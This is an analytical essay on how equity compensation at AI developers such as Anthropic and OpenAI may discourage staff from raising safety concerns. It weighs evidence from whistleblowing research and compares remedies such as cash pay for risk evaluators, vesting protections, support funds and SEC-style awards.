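The employee paid in cash can also lose a salary. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for Anthropic's staff software engineers. With a $400,000 salary, a 10% chance of dismissal and six months out of work, the expected cost of speaking up rises by $20,000 for each of the three employees. That is small compared with the new hire's $400,000.

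Job titles are a poor guide to which employees can afford to dissent. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* quotes the head of a private share marketplace, who expects early junior employees to do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. An early administrator who has sold some shares may be freer to speak than a senior safety researcher hired this year, although the researcher is much more likely to find something wrong with a model.

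How likely a concern is to lower the share price depends on how the employee raises it. A comment on a draft report is unlikely to affect the price. In case B, where the company lied to a regulator, reporting the lie could lead to an investigation that lowers the price considerably. The price also moves a great deal for other reasons. Anthropic's shares touched $115 on their first day and closed about 17% above the $83 issue price, then fell by up to 10% before trading opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

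The expected loss from a lower share price is fairly small for a single employee, but colleagues would lose money too. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, so even a 1% fall in the price would cost them more than $1 billion in total. An employee who doesn't fear dismissal might still worry about what those colleagues would think if they raised a concern.

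Raising a concern can also protect the share price. If it leads the company to fix a flaw that had a 2% chance of halving the price, the long-serving employee gains an expected $60,000, which cancels their expected loss from a lower price. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes a similar argument that people with shares should want to stop fraud before it grows. But the paper also cites Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that unrestricted stock makes whistleblowing less likely. This may be because people who can sell at any time expect to do so before the damage becomes public.

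### The study of stock options and whistleblowing

The best-known evidence that companies might use equity to keep staff quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied the stock options that companies gave ordinary employees while allegedly misreporting their finances. Their sample was 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). The researchers compared these firms' grants with grants at control firms and with the same firms' grants in years without misreporting.

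Firms issued 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting. Their grants to ordinary employees averaged 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at control firms. Among the misreporting firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

Stock options may give employees a strong reason to keep quiet, even if they own little of the company, because bad news can reduce an option's value by a larger percentage than the share price. For example, an employee with an option to buy at $70 when the share price is $83 could gain $13 a share by exercising it. If a scandal reduces the price by 30%, to about $58, a shareholder loses 30%, but the employee would gain nothing by exercising the option.

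The study doesn't prove that the companies granted options to keep employees quiet. A firm that inflates its results may be growing quickly or short of cash, and either is an ordinary reason to pay people in options. Comparing a firm with itself in other years rules out permanent differences between firms as an explanation, but not a change in the firm's circumstances during the fraud. Firms that granted more options may also have had less whistleblowing because they hid their fraud better or because fewer employees knew about it. The sample also excludes any firm that was never sued because its staff kept quiet.

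In a published reply, Sloan (2016) called the evidence that options discourage whistleblowing intriguing but "largely circumstantial". He wanted more research before anyone accepted the claim.

Options may also encourage employees to take part in the misconduct. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies managed their reported earnings more when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options. They did this mainly through business decisions, such as the timing of spending, rather than through accounting entries. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, and neither cash shortages nor overvalued shares explained the result. This study is also observational, but it suggests that some employees with options stay quiet because they are involved, not because they are afraid.

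The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. Anthropic's outstanding options have an average exercise price of $2.91, so a 30% fall in the share price from $83 would reduce their value by about 31%, hardly more than the fall in the shares. Competition with rivals that offer large grants also gives AI companies an obvious reason to do the same. The study is not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic grants shares to silence people, but a grant made purely to attract a researcher can still make them reluctant to speak up.

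### Dishonesty when a group shares the reward

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a shared reward from other influences inside a company. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi asked pairs of people to roll dice in private. The first player reported a number to the second, who then rolled and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player received that many euros. Honest pairs would match about one time in six, but the pairs reported a match about four times in five. People who did both rolls alone cheated less, reporting a match a little over half the time.

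Homewood and colleagues cite experiments by Balafoutas and colleagues (2020) with professional internal auditors as evidence that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward. They suggest that a model release, or a rise in an AI company's market value, could be such a reward and could lead staff to withhold information from an outside reviewer.

The dice players knew exactly what they had rolled, so these experiments are most relevant to case B, where people knowingly tell a regulator something false, and much less relevant to case C, where the researcher doesn't know how dangerous the model is. The sums were also small, and the only harm from lying was that the experimenters paid out more. People might be more honest when a lie could lead to deaths, or less honest when it protects millions of dollars. The players also had no chance to report a cheating partner, so the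 experiments can't show how shared rewards affect whistleblowing.

### Whether shares bias judgements of risk

The formula applies only once an employee has recognised a danger. Bias can keep them from recognising it, and someone who never becomes worried has no expected cost to calculate. Bias matters most in case C, where the evidence is ambiguous enough that an honest researcher could reach either conclusion.

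Anthropic employees have debated with critics online about whether equity biases their judgement. One employee argued that it had very little effect on theirs, because they had never noticed thinking about the share price when they argued for something that would cost the company money. They thought that friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job influenced them much more. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing thoughts about money is weak evidence. The critic is right on this point, but the employee may still be right that social pressure matters more. In that case, taking away the shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

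Another employee, a recent hire, accepted that the conflict of interest was real and that leaders had the most shares and influence. They took the equity anyway, partly to support family and future projects and partly to donate. They planned to live modestly enough to be comfortable if they left or the shares fell, and to give up the shares if the conflict later seemed too serious. They also pointed out that cash pay doesn't fully solve the problem, because a well-paid employee may keep quiet to protect a salary.

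Owning shares can make an employee's warning more convincing. Colleagues may listen more closely to someone who can say that a delay would cost them money too. Outsiders are less likely to be persuaded this way, because they often can't tell whether a warning about powerful AI helps or harms the share price.

Anthropic seems to share the worry about money. Fore describes an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, to answering that they wouldn't be happy and wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly worries that such large rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission.

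New staff at least learn from the question that the company might sacrifice their shares, but their answers probably don't predict their behaviour well. Candidates don't own the shares yet, and they know which answer the company would like. Some reportedly pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching. The question is also about a decision by the company, and an employee might accept such a decision calmly but still hesitate to raise the concern that led to it.

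### Shares pledged to charity

An employee's promise to give shares to charity removes some of the personal motive to protect the share price, but it can still leave a conflict of interest. The charity loses money if the price falls, and an employee who cares about its work may be just as reluctant to see that happen.

Anthropic's donation matching increases the amount at stake. According to one employee, the company matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee pledges $1 million in shares and the company adds $3 million in shares. If the share price then falls 20%, the charities lose $800,000, whereas the employee would have lost $200,000 without the pledge.

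The employee who doubted that equity affected their judgement had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their shares. They accepted that donations were a source of bias, but argued that their own made little difference. Colleagues planned to give far more to similar causes, so even without their own donations the employee would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a reasonable defence of keeping one's own shares, but if it is right, the wider problem is worse, because an employee could give up every share and still feel that the causes they care about depend on the company's share price.

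Having already sold shares helped the long-serving employee in the worked example, but it helps less when an employee plans to donate the money. A person's second $10 million changes their life much less than the first, so someone who has sold enough shares can lose the rest without much hardship. But a large charity can often do nearly as much good with the second $10 million as with the first, so an employee focused on donating may never feel they have raised enough to risk the remainder.

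Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to IBTimes UK. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price before tax and the cost of exercising any options. After giving away 80%, he would still have about $4 billion. A 20% fall in the share price would then cost him about $800 million and the recipients of his donations about $3.3 billion. He could easily afford his own loss, so the loss to the recipients might be the stronger temptation.

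Pledging shares also gives employees influence over the company. Anthropic has a class of shares that gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. By his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. There is a good argument for giving these votes to people who have promised not to keep the money. But if the trust wanted to hold back a valuable model, the employees with the most votes could be those whose chosen charities would lose the most.

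## Pay, compensation and rewards that would lower the cost of dissent

Developers write their own pay contracts, so they could reduce many of these financial pressures without a new law. Outsiders can help with support funds and cash awards. The table shows how seven remedies would affect the four problems that shares create for an employee with a safety concern.

| Remedy | Loss of unvested shares | Trouble selling | Lower share price | Biased judgement |
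|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cash pay for risk evaluators** | Removes | Removes | Removes | Reduces |
| **Shorter vesting** | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| **Equal selling terms for former staff** | No effect | Reduces | Reduces, once they sell | Little effect |
| **Vesting after a retaliatory dismissal** | Reduces | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| **Shares held by a trustee** | No effect | No effect at a private company | Reduces, as the trustee sells | Reduces slowly |
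| **Pay that depends on safe outcomes** | No effect | No effect | Partly offsets | Depends on the measure |
| **Outside support fund** | No effect | Helps during the wait | No effect | No effect |

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, proposed that AI companies give cash instead of shares to the staff who judge whether new models are safe. These evaluators would still have a salary and colleagues to worry about, but no stake in the share price.

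Commenters on the forum LessWrong worried about the cost of paying staff in cash instead of equity. One estimated that mid-level technical staff earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so moving 1,000 of them to cash would cost about $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff assess risk. If OpenAI replaced stock with cash for 100 people, at its recent average of $1.5 million in stock each, it would need about $150 million, or about 2% of the $7 billion it spent on buying staff shares in August 2026.

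Recruitment is a harder problem, because an evaluator on cash pay would have missed the rise in Anthropic's share price in 2026 while colleagues who made the models more capable got rich. Some people would accept that, but a strong researcher who cares about both safety and money might avoid the job. The company could offer evaluators extra cash, though nobody can know in advance how much would be enough.

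The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The engineer in case A tests models and the employee in case B works on monitoring, so both probably would. The researcher in case C has read the test results but may have an ordinary research job with ordinary shares. One commenter preferred that no technical or policy staff hold equity, which would cover case C but cost much more. A narrow definition would make it harder for researchers to join the evaluation team, because they would have to give up or sell their shares first. Still, to write the definition, the company would have to settle who is responsible for each assessment, which it should do anyway.

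Even if evaluators were paid in cash, the executives who read their reports would still have a financial stake in the company. Anthropic's chief executive, who helps decide whether each risk assessment is adequate, would keep his shares. One suggestion on a forum was that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust employ a member of the alignment science team, who would have no equity and would report directly to the Trust. Anthropic could not fire that person, and the report would not have to go through executives with shares.

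The main argument against paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that colleagues give more weight to a warning from someone who holds shares, though the commenter who raised this still favoured cash. Someone replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, and that its risk management is broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. Companies should work that way, but at one that doesn't, an evaluator without shares might be more honest and less influential. Cash pay would therefore work best if evaluators also had a right to a written answer and access to the board.

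### No equity for outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Equity gives the employee who writes Anthropic's own risk report the same motive to play down a danger as it would give an evaluator. There is some reason to be stricter with outsiders, because the public relies on them for a second opinion, but that opinion starts from evidence that insiders collected.

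An evaluator without shares can still depend on the company. Clubic reports that Anthropic's statement also rules out financial and operational dependence, yet the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. METR's terms at OpenAI are free use of models but no payment, and its *Featured Research* page shows that these are its usual terms.

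*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' association, for independence rules that don't cover recent employment or pending job offers. The post imagines an evaluator who has given away his shares in a company and then, during the evaluation, gets a job offer from it at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical. Paying a company's own evaluators in cash instead of shares wouldn't remove every such incentive either, since they may still hope for a promotion or a move to a team that gets shares.

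### Vesting and selling terms

**Shorter vesting** reduces what an employee can lose if dismissed. If Anthropic's shares vested monthly from the first day, Jacob Coxon would have kept about a twelfth of a four-year grant when he left after four months. Keeping those shares would have slightly weakened his claim to Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. A company could also replace one large joining grant with a smaller grant each year. A new hire who received $1 million a year instead of $4 million over four years would never have more than $1 million unvested from these grants, unless the share price rose.

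Figures in The Business Times imply that about $46 billion of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's options had not vested at the end of September. Companies use unvested shares to keep staff, so shortening vesting to help the few who want to object would reduce everyone's incentive to stay. Shorter vesting also lets people keep more shares when they leave, which gives them a continuing reason to care about the share price.

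**Equal selling terms** would help people who have already left. The company would promise that former staff can sell at the same price, up to the same limit and with the same priority as current staff, whatever they have said about the company. A promise about price alone is not enough, because the company could still give current staff priority, as OpenAI did in a 2024 sale. Anthropic comes closer to equal terms. IBTimes UK reports that its April 2026 tender offer included former employees, and its selling schedule since the listing also includes them. But if a private company holds no sale for two years, equal terms won't help former staff sell during that time.

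**Immediate vesting after retaliation** is a contract term under which all of an employee's unvested shares vest if a court or arbitrator finds that the company dismissed them for raising a concern. The employee would receive the shares rather than their value in money, so no court would have to value them. The company should put the shares in escrow, an account that neither side controls, on the day of the dismissal so that it can't cancel them during the case.

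The employee would still have to prove retaliation. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would have got nothing from such a clause until someone independent had ruled on why the company dismissed them.

### The new hire under two remedies

The new hire in the earlier worked example has a $4 million grant, none of it vested. Raising a concern carries a 10% chance of dismissal and a 5% chance that the share price falls by 20%. This version adds a salary of $400,000 and six months out of work after a dismissal.

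The first remedy replaces the grant with an extra $1 million a year in cash for four years. The second keeps the grant but vests all of it if an arbitrator finds retaliation. A dismissed employee is assumed to have a 50% chance of winning the arbitration.

| | No remedy | Cash pay | Vesting after a finding of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unvested shares** | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| **Expected loss of shares from dismissal** | $400,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
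| **Expected loss from a lower share price** | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Expected loss of cash pay** | $20,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| **Expected cost** | **$460,000** | **$70,000** | **$260,000** |

Cash pay reduces the expected cost by about 85%, and the vesting clause reduces it by about 43%. But the example assumes that the employee soon finds another job with the same cash pay and that the new employer doesn't replace the lost shares. If a rival offered another $4 million grant, cash would have a much smaller advantage. A rival might well do that for someone whose shares were worth $4 million when they joined. It is less likely if the shares were worth $1.25 million in April and rose with Anthropic's price, because the rival would be paying for a gain in another company's shares.

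The vesting clause also doesn't change the worst outcome, in which an employee is dismissed, loses the case and forfeits all $4 million. Someone frightened of that may not care much that the average outcome has improved.

### Trustees and pay for safe outcomes

A trustee could hold an employee's vested shares and decide when to sell them, without telling the employee. The employee could then no longer time a safety report to suit a sale. Anthropic's advance trading plans already do part of this. Mint reports that the plans should also let executives discuss sensitive information more openly with staff, which could help potential dissenters learn of a problem. Employees with such plans still know what they own, but they would gradually stop knowing under a trustee, who would replace the company's shares with other investments. The arrangement would exclude unvested shares because the employee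 doesn't own them yet.

Pay could also depend on whether AI is developed safely. One forum commenter suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world develops AI that safely brings enormous benefits. Ordinary shares can rise for years while a danger grows, so windfall equity would at least give staff a financial reason to care about the long-term outcome. But the payout might be decades away, and someone would have to judge whether the condition had been met.

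A bonus for avoiding incidents is easier to administer but could discourage reporting. If 20 people on a team each lose a $50,000 bonus when someone reports a serious incident, a tester who reports one costs the team $1 million. The bonus should reward prompt reporting instead of a low number of reports.

Another commenter asked why companies shouldn't pay evaluators only when they prove a danger, and then with a huge prize. The objection was that only people with other income could afford the job, and that anyone short of money would be easier to influence. The scheme would also pay nothing to an evaluator who correctly found a model safe.

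### Funds for legal and living costs

An outside fund could pay for a lawyer and cover living costs after a dismissal. It can't replace a $4 million grant, but it can help a new employee with few savings get through the first year. The most useful payment may be a small one for legal advice before the employee says anything, because whether the law protects a report can depend on who receives it.

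*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that 89 whistleblowers in other industries took about a year on average to find a new job. A fund that replaced half of a $400,000 salary for a year would spend $200,000 per person, so $10 million would support 50 people before legal costs.

The fund should decide quickly, based on whether the concern was reasonable rather than whether it proved correct, because proof might take years or never come. It should also promise support in advance. The proposal to reward Daniel Kokotajlo came only after he had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, so it couldn't have influenced his decision, though it may encourage others.

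A support fund's donors could also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's rules allow donors to have such stakes. If the fund's main donors held Anthropic shares, a dismissed Anthropic employee might wonder whether it would pay for a case that could lower the shares' value. The fund should publish its donors' holdings and keep donors out of decisions about individual cases.

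### Cash awards from the US securities regulator

Whistleblower awards pay people for useful information instead of reducing what they lose by speaking up. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes the agency's large programme of this kind. To qualify, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Someone who used the company's internal reporting system first may get a higher percentage.

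Employees can't count on SEC whistleblower awards to cover regular expenses such as a mortgage. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year and refused awards to 275. One successful whistleblower explained complicated transactions and identified important witnesses, but received no payment because the agency had not collected any money when it issued its order. In the first quarter of the next fiscal year, the agency denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Whistleblower Network News also reported that by August the agency had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people.

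The programme offers nothing to the researcher in case C, because the company broke no rule and so owes no fine. An employee who warns early enough for the company to fix a problem may also earn nothing, since there may never be a violation to punish. Awards tied to fines are therefore largest after serious wrongdoing, even though safety warnings are most useful before any harm occurs.

Copying the programme into California's SB 53 would not solve this. A case with a single maximum penalty of $1 million would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. Even without a threshold, a 30% award would be $300,000, less than the new hire's expected cost of $460,000. Legislators could instead let an agency pay a fixed award for information that led it to order a new test or a safeguard, whether or not anyone paid a fine.

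### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), is the best-known study of whether rewards work. They began with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. After removing smaller and foreign companies, dismissed cases and low settlements, they had 216 alleged frauds at companies with at least $750 million in assets. They read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

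Company insiders such as new managers revealed some of the frauds while running the business. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the SEC 7%. Employees often learn of a fraud just by doing their jobs, while outsiders have to look for it.

In 10 of the 27 employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the 17 whose names became known, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. This figure comes from a small sample and relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts. It also excludes employees who expected worse and kept quiet.

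Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The researchers think money explains the gap. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and under the US False Claims Act a person who sues over a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Two whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million each, and a third received $70 million. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for regulated industries and the number of management layers, though healthcare may differ in ways they couldn't measure.

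The study found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 made employees more likely to come forward. Its data end in 2004, so this is weak evidence that such protection is ineffective.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample of more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Employees reported being fired in more than a third of cases and reported no retaliation in 21%. Whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues, while the expected award was about $140,000, enough to cover the loss for more than 20 years. However, the researchers estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they would have missed a loss that didn't make someone move. At an AI developer the main loss would be shares, and $140,000 is less than a third of the expected cost to the new hire.

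### False and strategic reports

Large rewards might tempt people to make weak or false accusations. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting shareholder suits that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. These made up a smaller share of suits in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries.

Dey and colleagues had a better test, because appeals courts raised the potential rewards for whistleblowers in some parts of the country at different times. Whistleblowers there filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The extra suits do not seem to have been mostly baseless. The Justice Department should drop baseless suits quickly, but it investigated for 36.5% longer on average and joined a slightly larger share. Companies also settled slightly more often, though a company may settle a weak case to avoid the cost of fighting it. The share of people who first reported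 inside their company did not fall.

Open reporting systems attract many useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The SEC can permanently bar people who keep filing frivolous award claims, and it barred five that year. An agency with only a few AI specialists would need similar powers, because a convincing but mistaken claim about a model could take weeks to check.

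Rewards can also encourage people to delay reporting, since a fraud that grows may lead to a larger fine and a larger award. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay, as it did eight times that year. An award for AI safety information would need the same rule, because a few weeks' delay could let a dangerous model reach the public.

An employee who expects to be fired might also report a concern to gain protection. In the 2009 study, 29% of the cases with a named employee also involved a wrongful dismissal suit, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired these employees for speaking or they had spoken in revenge. Immediate vesting would strengthen the incentive to make such a report, because a finding of retaliation could be worth millions. Dated records of the employee's performance and of when the concern first came up would help an arbitrator decide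 whether the firing was retaliation.
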